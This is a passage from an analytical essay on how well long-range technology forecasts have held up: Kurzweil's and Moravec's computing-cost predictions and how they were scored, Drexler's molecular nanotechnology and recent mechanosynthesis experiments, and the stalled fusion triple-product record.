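| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2019 | not by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2023 | not by 2025 |

The supercomputer forecasts did well, partly because a government that wants a faster machine can buy more processors. A buyer with only $1,000 has to wait for the price to fall. Kurzweil's forecasts of how much computing $1,000 would buy required the fastest growth of all and were the least accurate.

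Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, faults Kurzweil for studying the shape of the curve and ignoring what produced it. Luu recalls that around the time Kurzweil was writing, even undergraduate classes covered the coming end of Dennard scaling. Moravec had reasonably answered such warnings by pointing out that engineers published many articles in the mid-1970s explaining why chips were about to stop improving, and that progress then sped up. The engineers of 2000 were right about clock speeds, but computing per dollar kept growing on graphics chips, at roughly half the pace Kurzweil expected.

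### When did $1,000 buy Moravec's brain?

In 2022 the best-value graphics cards performed just over 50 billion operations per second per dollar, according to the figures in the previous section. A thousand dollars in 1998 had the buying power of about $1,800 in 2022, enough for about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is within 10% of Moravec's 10¹⁴. A graphics card also needs a computer around it. If that doubles the cost, the date for reaching 10¹⁴ moves to about 2024, which is still within his forecast of the 2020s.

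He was right partly because he allowed some extra time. By his account, AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998. Doubling every year from there would have reached 100 million MIPS around 2016, while doubling every 18 months would have taken until 2024.

The date also depends on what counts as an operation. The calculation above uses 32-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 binary digits. 16-bit arithmetic is less precise but good enough for neural networks. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that went on sale in 2018 for $1,199, could do about 110 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If those operations count, Moravec's level arrived in 2018.

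Counting ordinary instructions on an ordinary processor gives a far later date. Suppose $1,000 buys a processor with 16 cores, each running at 5 GHz and completing five instructions per cycle. That processor would run at 400,000 MIPS, which is 250 times too slow. If speed doubled every two years, closing the gap would take another 16 years.

The graphics count seems the fairest of these. Moravec counted Deep Blue's chess chips as the MIPS that a general-purpose computer would need to do the same job, and graphics chips are well suited to finding edges in an image. The choice of count can still matter more than everything else in the comparison. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a sceptical blog post, lists the same model of Apple desktop at either 3 billion operations a second, based on its clock speed, or 11 trillion, based on its arithmetic throughput. The lower figure is a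 mistake because it treats a machine with many cores as if it did one thing at a time, but it is common in such comparisons.

From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's curve assumed simple neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, so his forecast should be judged by the most generous count of operations. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 money. Nvidia rates it at 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, using 4-bit numbers and a technique that skips some of the zeros. Per $1,000, that is about a seventh of what Kurzweil forecast for the early 2020s. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card reaches only about 1/200 of the forecast.

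Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that computers would keep having about one byte of memory for each operation per second, as they had throughout their history, and Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090, one of the best-value cards of 2022, does 83 trillion operations a second, roughly matching his estimate of the brain's speed on schedule. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less than he thought a humanlike machine would need.

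### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil made many specific predictions in 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he reviewed 108 of them himself and judged 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct", or 94% altogether.

Independent scores are much lower. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split Kurzweil's account of 2009 into 172 statements. Of the eighteen people who volunteered to judge them, nine did so, rating the statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false.

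Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements of 105 statements. They marked about a quarter true or weakly true and half plainly false. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. Most of these concerned virtual reality realistic enough for people to touch each other through it.

Luu started from a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil's business partner, Peter Diamandis, had cited them as 86% accurate, but Luu put the figure at 7%. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. The people he found more accurate, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%, knew their own field in depth and mostly kept to it. Luu says the comparison could be biased because he took the futurists from an existing list and picked the better forecasters from memory.

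Scorers have put Kurzweil's accuracy anywhere from 7% to 94%, which suggests that they were measuring different things. A score depends partly on how the scorer divides a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed forecast scored 50%. It is also hard to say what score would be good, because a forecaster who makes only safe predictions can reach 100%, and Kurzweil's were often bold. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* notes that the writer Holden Karnofsky, relying on Armstrong's two assessments, rated Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre".

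The totals also mix predictions about hardware with predictions about what computers would do, and these fared differently. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 wrote that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done better on software. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube chips, which never replaced silicon. He also expected reliable speech recognition, live captions and translation of ordinary conversation, which became common only in the few years before 2020. According to the commenter, nobody in 1999 would have predicted these by extrapolating from the performance of existing speech and translation programs.

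This is the opposite of what one would expect from a forecaster whose method was to extrapolate hardware.

### Does hardware supply the algorithms?

The main objection to all these forecasts was that faster computers would not be intelligent without the right programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy joking that the field lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, nobody could use hardware trends to predict when intelligent machines would arrive, because their arrival depended on unpredictable scientific breakthroughs.

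Moravec replied that AI had stagnated for lack of hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because research budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. When researchers' computing power began to double every year after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles.

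In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found a weak point in Moravec's argument by asking whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depended on the computing power available to the typical researcher, a funder could speed up progress enormously by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he and Bostrom proposed studying the brain to get the software. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he admitted that the software problem is hard to analyse rigorously, but added that this applies equally to people who are confident that machines will never think.

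In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". This training method, which researchers had used since the 1980s, adjusts each connection in a network according to how much it contributed to the error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to train a network of 650,000 neurons on two graphics cards made for video games. Their network won the leading image-recognition contest, getting 15% of the images wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Researchers have since applied the same basic method to far larger networks with far more data, and the results have kept improving.

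This favours Moravec over McCarthy. An important algorithm had existed for decades, but it looked like a dead end to well-informed people because their computers were too small. Besides more computing power, researchers needed enormous collections of text and images, and they also had to invent better network designs after 2012. The plan to copy the brain contributed little. Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012, and AI developers went ahead without those rules.

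Moravec came closest to describing how companies now build AI. He wrote that large computers "at the factory" would process large training sets under human supervision, and that the maker would then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Yet he did not apply this idea to his forecast of when AI would arrive. He argued that AI would have to wait for the $1,000 machine, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. But a company that can copy a trained program millions of times can afford to spend a great deal on training it once.

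The brain estimates therefore turned out to matter less than expected. They give the computing power needed to run a mind, but training may be the most expensive part of creating one. A brain performing 10¹⁴ operations a second for 20 years performs about 6 × 10²² operations. By 2025 developers were using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single leading model, over a thousand times as many. It is hard to predict from the price of a home computer when somebody will pay for that much training.

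### The forecasts for the 2020s, seen from late 2026

In 1999 Kurzweil listed some things that computers could not yet do: describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table, summarise a film, tell a dog from a cat, recognise humour or tie a pair of shoelaces. By late 2026 an ordinary chatbot can do all of these except tie shoelaces, which robot arms have done in a laboratory. He also predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, which was at most a few years too early.

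Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers would slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to reach the peaks by about 2048. The foothills are now largely under water. AI systems have proved theorems that eluded mathematicians for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But AI systems learned to hold conversations much earlier than Moravec's picture suggests, while robots still have trouble with housework. He had expected machines to learn to get around in the world before they could talk about it.

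Some of the forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil wrote that by 2029 "the software for intelligence will have been largely mastered" and that an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. The hardware forecast is almost certainly wrong, because $1,000 does not yet buy the computing power of one brain by his definition. The software forecast is much closer to coming true. AI systems still fail at plenty of paid work that a competent freelancer could do, but at the current rate of progress they could improve a lot in the three years left. His book also predicted that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and that most people would believe them. Chatbots can already claim to be conscious, but whether any of them is conscious remains disputed.

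In 1998, Bostrom set out a case for superhuman AI by 2033. In 2008, he clarified that he had meant only to present the arguments in favour, and that he put the probability below 50%. He also noted that there had apparently been no major breakthrough yet. A supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power three years earlier.

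## Why did molecular nanotechnology never produce a trend to extrapolate?

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology, or building objects molecule by molecule, had no past trend to extrapolate, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil could start from the price of computing, which had been falling for decades. The supporters predicted growth far faster than Moore's law once somebody built the first machine that could assemble objects this way, but nobody has built one.

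### Drexler's proposal

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took inspiration from living cells. Ribosomes are molecular machines that read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins in the right order. Some proteins work as motors, hinges and pumps. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that engineers who could design new proteins could build machines that hold two molecules in exactly the right position to react.

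Chemists normally mix substances and rely on heat to knock the molecules together at random. If a large molecule has a hundred similar bonds, it is hard to change just one of them. A machine could pick out a bond by its position alone. Making or breaking bonds this way is now called mechanosynthesis.

Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler planned to use them to build a second generation of machines from stiff, tightly bonded materials. The new machines could work in a vacuum and use molecular fragments so reactive that water would destroy them.

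Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a protein would fold, which looked like a serious obstacle to the first step. Drexler answered that engineers only had to find some new proteins that folded predictably, not understand every natural one. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even a tiny fraction would be plenty.

In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular assemblers that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his example of a machine with a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into more than 68 billion. If made of carbon, they would together weigh about a milligram, and after another eight hours of doubling the total would be about a tonne.

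Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced these tiny replicators with desktop-sized factories, in which conveyors and computer-controlled arms would join small parts into larger ones. Such factories would be fast because a part a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. Since those products could include another factory, the number of factories could also grow exponentially.

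### A doubling time without a starting date

If every machine copies itself in time T, the number of machines at time t is

N(t) = 2^((t − t₀)/T)

where t₀ is the date of the first machine. Drexler's example puts T at 17 minutes. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, analysed a simple design that would need 28 hours. In his study, which the Foresight Institute hosts (Drexler co-founded it to prepare society for such technologies), 60 doublings take 69 days and yield 10¹⁸ machines, enough to make objects of everyday size. At Drexler's rate, the same 60 doublings take 17 hours.

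A hundredfold disagreement about the doubling time thus shifts the result by about ten weeks, whereas a mistake about t₀ could shift it by a century, and nobody had any data from which to estimate t₀. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in his foreword to Drexler's book that "once that atom-stacking process starts", fifty years could bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times, but he did not say when it would start.

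Drexler warned in 1981 that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of the 1991 book he wrote with two co-authors, called the timetable unpredictable and mentioned ten, fifty and a hundred years as possibilities. Kurzweil was more definite. In his endorsement of the 2006 edition of Drexler's book, he saw a clear roadmap "over the next couple of decades to the full realization" of the idea. Those two decades have passed, and no assembler or nanofactory exists.

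### The debate with Smalley

In September 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule and was a leading advocate of government spending on nanotechnology. The dispute ended in December 2003 with four letters in a chemists' news magazine. Baum (2003) introduced them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

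Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would not have room for all the manipulators it needed. In a reaction each atom affects its neighbours, so he thought each one would need a separate manipulator, and manipulators are also made of atoms. Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two molecules. A machine could fix one to a surface and bring the other to it on a single tool. The remaining atoms would not need manipulators, because they are already attached to their neighbours.

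Smalley also predicted a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler's side accepted this for some reactions but not for all. They pointed out that ribosomes build proteins without having either problem. That is a good answer to Smalley's claim that both problems are fundamental, because a single working counterexample refutes it.

Smalley then argued that the ribosome counted against Drexler, because ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and biology can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from solutions and vapours, and machines would add control over where each reaction happens.

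Smalley's last and best objection was that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. To get the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of them. Drexler answered that you could choose different molecules or a different target whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". Theory couldn't settle this, and in 2003 there were hardly any experiments.

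In his opening letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that when scientists say something is possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, but when they say it's impossible, they are probably wrong. Drexler meant this as a rebuttal to Smalley's doubts about molecular nanotechnology, but it has turned out that Drexler's side underestimated how long the technology would take.

### The 2006 review

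In 2003 Congress ordered a review by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. A draft of the law called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but according to a Foresight Institute interview in Nanotechnology Now, somebody changed this to "molecular self-assembly" at the last minute. Nobody doubted that self-assembly was possible, as molecules drift together and arrange themselves whenever water freezes.

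The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) confirmed that self-assembly can make materials and simple devices. It warned that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the more parts a product has, the smaller the share that comes out right. Proposed machines for making large objects atom by atom would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency.

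On whether his designs would achieve this, Drexler quotes the committee as finding that such properties "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee recommended funding experiments, and Drexler welcomed its judgement as the first competent one in twenty years. It was more favourable to him than Smalley's verdict, but the committee had found no reason to expect a nanofactory by any particular date.

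The National Research Council committee did extend one measured trend, the width of the narrowest wires on chips, which was then 90 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). It calculated that if this width kept halving every five years, factories would work at the scale of single atoms in about 40 years. Eight halvings do bring 90 nanometres down to 0.35, roughly the width of an atom. But the forecast was about printing chips, a different technology from Drexler's, and chipmakers have since fallen well behind that pace.

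### Where the nanotechnology money went

"Nanotechnology" became a large government programme. Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for it between the launch of the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and fiscal year 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*. The programme covered research for any purpose on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, including the particles, coatings and thin fibres that many laboratories were already studying. Drexler writes that researchers found interest in their work multiplied once they called it nanotechnology.

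He also writes that the programme's founders spent "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. He blames popular stories about tiny robots that multiply out of control and eat the world. Researchers working on coatings disliked being associated with these stories, and found it easiest to dismiss everything connected with Drexler as nonsense. Smalley openly worried that the fears raised by these stories would threaten public support for the field.

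Some politicians apparently thought they were funding Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine of technology and society, argued that lawmakers who discussed its industrial promise had molecular manufacturing in mind rather than products such as stain-free trousers. Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, disagreed. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports that he explained the change in the 2003 law by saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

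A forecaster who tracked spending on nanotechnology would therefore have seen impressive growth and learned nothing about assemblers.

### What experimenters have done so far

Physicists have been moving single atoms since 1990 with scanning tunnelling microscopes, which hold a sharp tip just above a surface and map it by the electric current that flows across the gap. The first atoms they moved lay loosely on a metal surface, and strongly bonded atoms are harder to move. In 2003, the year of the Drexler–Smalley letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed the tip of a related microscope gently against silicon and pulled out single chosen atoms by mechanical force.

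The usual problem with such experiments is that nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) solved this by reversing the arrangement. Their tip is a silicon chip, and they build on its flat top. The tools are identical three-legged molecules that stand on the opposite surface. Each molecule can image the chip and then react with it.

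To remove one hydrogen atom from the chip, the team first used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from a molecule, exposing a reactive carbon end. They lined this end up with the chosen hydrogen atom and turned the voltage off. Then they moved the two closer together by 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre), roughly the width of a silicon atom, drew back and took an image. If nothing had changed, they tried again, going 50 picometres further. In their main example, the hydrogen moved to the molecule at 350 picometres. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials, in a vacuum at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero.

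*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same tool to add atoms. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, which left two reactive silicon atoms, and pressed the tool against that spot. When they pulled back, the tool broke and left a pair of carbon atoms on the chip. This succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and attached new pairs to earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms.

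This is strong evidence against Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion cannot produce precise chemistry, because it involved no water or enzyme, and the machine moved only in a straight line during the decisive step.

Smalley's warning about unwanted reactions has held up better. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the tool on bare silicon without preparing the site, and it delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The researchers then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of its one germanium atom, and this removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Drexler had recommended changing the reactants in this way when a reaction gives the wrong product, but the list of reactions is still very short.

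All three experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise the method and keeps the underlying data private. Its staff include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who co-wrote Drexler's first reply to Smalley, in 2001.

### How far a 93% success rate goes

If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody repairs mistakes, a structure that takes n steps comes out perfect with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.93, that probability is 48% after ten steps and about 0.07% after a hundred, or one perfect structure in 1,400.

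In real sequences, the success rate varies from step to step. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of about 70% for the whole pattern.

Detecting errors helps a great deal only if the operator can also repair them. If she notices every mistake but has to discard the structure and start again, completing 100 steps would take about 20,000 attempted steps on average. If she can undo the mistake and repeat the step, it would take about 108, plus the repairs.

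Inspection will also miss some errors. Drexler wrote in 1981 that the final error rate is roughly the original error rate times the share of errors that inspection misses. If inspection misses 1% of errors and the operator repairs the rest, a 7% error rate falls to 0.07%. The table compares this with the success rates on bare and prepared silicon.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
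|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, bare silicon | 0.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 93%, prepared silicon | 48% | 0.07% | almost 0 |
| 99.93%, with inspection and repair | 99% | 93% | 50% |

The Ottawa team already inspects its work by taking an image after every attempt. Repair is harder because different mistakes need different reactions. Blue and colleagues have demonstrated one repair, picking up a stray silicon atom, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

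A billion-atom assembler is much further away. If each atom takes one step, the error rate would have to be about one in 1.4 billion for an even chance of building it without a flaw. That seems physically plausible, since Drexler cites cells that copy DNA with about one error in 100 billion units. But the experiments cannot yet show anything close to that reliability, because even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2%. Placing a billion atoms at one a minute would also take 1,900 years.

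Two recent demonstrations from one laboratory cannot support a forecast of progress. The laboratory removed one hydrogen atom in December 2025 and made a pattern of 18 carbon atoms in May 2026. Extrapolating from those two points would give a doubling every five weeks and a billion atoms around the end of 2028.

### Politics or a lack of products?

Drexler attributes the slow progress to politics, writing that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. Hall similarly claims in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established researchers captured the money meant for the new field and turned against the people who had proposed it.

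The Ottawa results give this some support. A team there pursued mechanosynthesis directly, with money from the Canadian government and a banknote-printing company, and made it work. Somebody might have done the same years earlier if the American programme had set aside even 1% of its budget for it.

But politics in Washington can't explain why nobody built an assembler in Japan or Europe, which had their own nanotechnology programmes. Private investors were also free to ignore the taboo. They stayed away because a half-finished assembler is useless. The first transistors were poor by later standards, but people bought them and the revenue paid for better ones. A machine that can place 18 carbon atoms at the temperature of liquid helium has no customers except researchers. According to Contrary Research, Drexler said in 2022 that the field was still "building tools that will enable us to build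 tools".

Because the field had no products to sell along the way, it depended on patrons, so it mattered a great deal when the main patron lost interest. More money would probably have brought the first experiments forward, but it is much less clear that it would have produced steady exponential progress, because there would still have been few reliable reactions and nothing to sell.

Protein design, the first step of Drexler's 1981 plan, is a useful comparison because it did have customers. Drug companies and biologists could use a new protein even if nobody ever built a nanofactory. By 2006, according to Drexler, researchers could design and make a new protein in weeks and a folded DNA structure with a million atoms in one working day. Progress was also easy to measure. Since 1994 researchers have held a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures nobody has published,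 and judges score the predictions against the real shapes.

Protein designers have made some of the machine parts Drexler imagined. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies*, Courbet, Hansen and colleagues (2022) designed protein axles and rotors that self-assembled as planned. But nobody has used protein machines to build the dry, rigid machines of Drexler's second generation. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports little success in making working versions in the decades since he proposed them.

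## Why did fusion's record curve flatten after the 1990s?

Fusion researchers had a measured trend, which supporters of molecular nanotechnology lacked, and it was one of the steepest in physics. Between 1969 and 1995, the usual measure of fusion progress rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months on average, which was faster than Moore's law. In the three decades since, no machine of the same type has set a new record.

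Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and produces energy, as in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei combine into helium and release a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The tokamak, a Soviet invention, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring, away from the walls. Laser machines instead crush a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart.

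### What the triple product measures

A hot plasma constantly loses heat, and the question is whether fusion can make up the loss. Each nucleus has to meet another one, so the fusion power in a cubic metre grows with the square of the density, n. At the temperatures that suit a power plant, it also grows roughly with the square of the temperature, T. The heat stored in that cubic metre is proportional to n × T, and it leaks away over a time τ, the energy confinement time. Therefore

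fusion power ÷ heat loss ∝ (n² × T²) ÷ (n × T ÷ τ) = n × T × τ

This is the triple product. Physicists give it in keV s/m³, where 1 keV of temperature is about 11.6 million degrees.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021) calculate in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that a pure, uniform plasma at 14 keV needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ to release as much energy as its heaters supply, and 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite, or stay hot with the heaters off. Real plasmas contain impurities and are hot and dense only in the middle, where experimenters measure them, so the practical thresholds are higher. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* gives about 5 × 10²¹ for a power plant.

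Scientific gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q of 1 is called breakeven, but a power plant at breakeven would be useless, because it loses energy both when it turns heat into electricity and when it turns electricity back into heat for the plasma. The electricity it can sell, for each unit it uses to run itself, is

a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

where a is the share of the heaters' electricity that reaches the plasma and b is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity. If a is 50% and b is 40%, a plant with a Q of 4 can just keep itself running. With a Q of 20 it sells 3.2 units for each one it uses. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants will need a Q of about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers, which waste far more of the energy that goes into them. They also warn that gain is only one condition. A plant has to be safe,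 easy enough to repair and cheap enough to compete.

### The record, date by date

The table lists tokamak records from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), omitting a few early ones. The last column gives the doubling time since the record in the row above.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
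| 1972 | ST, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 months |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 10 months |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | about 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | about 9 years |

The record doubled 15.3 times in the 26 years between the first row and the last, or once every 1.7 years. Fusion physicists liked to plot this curve beside Moore's law, noting that both quantities doubled about every two years. The comparison was fair on average, though fusion doubled slightly faster than that.

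Growth slowed during the period this average covers, though. The record doubled in less than a year until 1978, and then each doubling took longer and longer. A forecaster in 1995 who drew a straight line from the first point to the last would have expected the record to reach the power-plant level of 5 × 10²¹ by about 1999 and to be about 300,000 times its 1995 level by 2026. A forecaster who used only the last three points would have been much more cautious.

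Part of the early slowdown is an artefact of the metric, the triple product. The Alcator machines achieved high triple products with dense plasmas at 1.5 keV or less, too cool for a power plant. Below about 4.3 keV, a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more energy than its own fusion can return to it, however well the magnets confine it. JET's record plasma of 1991 reached 18.6 keV, more than ten times as hot as Alcator C's, which brought it much closer to breakeven than a fivefold rise in the triple product suggests.

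The flat record since 1995 also leaves out some progress. JET, the largest European tokamak, released 22 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse in 1997, 59 in 2021 and 69 in 2023. It increased the total by running for longer at a lower gain of 0.33 to 0.37. Its operators were preparing for their next machine and weren't trying to break the old records.

### Which tokamak holds the record?

Three machines have a claim, and the answer depends on the definition.

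TFTR, at Princeton, holds the triple-product record in Wurzel and Hsu's list with its shot of February 1995 (their text gives 1996). The operators of JT-60U, in Japan, reported about 1.5 × 10²¹ for 1996, nearly twice TFTR's figure. The results differ because the teams calculated confinement time differently. Confinement time is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes. While a plasma is still warming up, some of the heating power raises its temperature. The Japanese team subtracted that power before calculating the loss, which gives a longer confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu count all the heating power, as the Princeton team did, and by that method the best JT-60U shot of 1996 scores 5.1 × 10²⁰.

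JET holds the tokamak record for gain (Q). In 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating. Wurzel and Hsu put its Q at 0.63, while Physics World's *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability* gives 0.67. The JT-60U team claimed a Q of 1.25 in 1998, but their machine could not handle tritium, so they ran it on deuterium and calculated the Q that a deuterium-tritium mix would have produced.

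TFTR's shot with the record triple product had a Q of only 0.16. Nine months earlier the same machine had reached 0.28 with a triple product a third lower, and JET's best shot reached 0.63 with an even lower one. TFTR's plasma was at 43 keV, well above the range in which a higher temperature brings much more fusion, so much of its triple product did not raise Q. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

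### Why one more data point came to cost billions

The simplest way to keep a plasma hot for longer is to make it bigger. Heat has to travel from the centre to the edge, and if it spreads by diffusion, doubling the distance makes it take four times as long. But bigger tokamaks cost more and take longer to build.

Fusion research at first advanced in small, quick steps. A Soviet team announced results from its T-3 tokamak in 1968, and British physicists flew to Moscow with a laser instrument to check them. Princeton then converted an existing machine into a tokamak in six months (Meade, 2009, *50 Years of Fusion Research*). During the 1970s laboratories built many medium-sized tokamaks, each of which could test an idea and set a record.

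After the oil embargo of 1973, governments paid for much larger machines. The American fusion budget grew 15-fold in ten years. TFTR, JET and JT-60 raised the plasma volume from about 1 cubic metre to between 35 and 100, and the heating power from 0.1 megawatts to between 20 and 40. They took about six years to build. Meade notes that their designers committed to this increase before finishing the research the machines depended on.

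In 1981 experimenters unexpectedly found that the harder they heated a plasma, the faster it lost its heat. This threatened the goals of all the large tokamaks, which were still under construction. In 1982 a German team discovered a state called H-mode, in which the edge of the plasma insulates the rest much better, and this partly offset the extra heat loss. The large tokamaks reached fusion temperatures, but none reached breakeven.

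The next machine had to be larger still. ITER, which seven partners are building in France, should hold about 800 cubic metres of plasma and produce ten times as much fusion power as is used to heat it. Its designers aim for 200,000 megajoules in a pulse, nearly 3,000 times JET's record. Fusion Energy Base puts the cost at over $25 billion.

Few governments could afford such a machine alone, so they pooled their money, and researchers went from dozens of experiments to one. The United States joined the ITER project in 1992, left in 1997 and came back in 2003. In 2009 the official schedule had first plasma in 2018 and deuterium–tritium fuel in about 2022. Meade already doubted the second date and wrote "2027?" beside it. The project moved the two dates to 2025 and 2035 in 2016, then to 2034 and 2039 in 2024, which put deuterium–tritium fuel about 17 years later than in the 2009 schedule.

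Some of the delay came from ordinary manufacturing problems. Sections of the vacuum vessel did not fit together well enough to weld, and cooling pipes corroded and cracked. These problems held up further records because progress depended on a single machine. If there had been many machines, other laboratories could have carried on while one made repairs.

### Forecasts and funding

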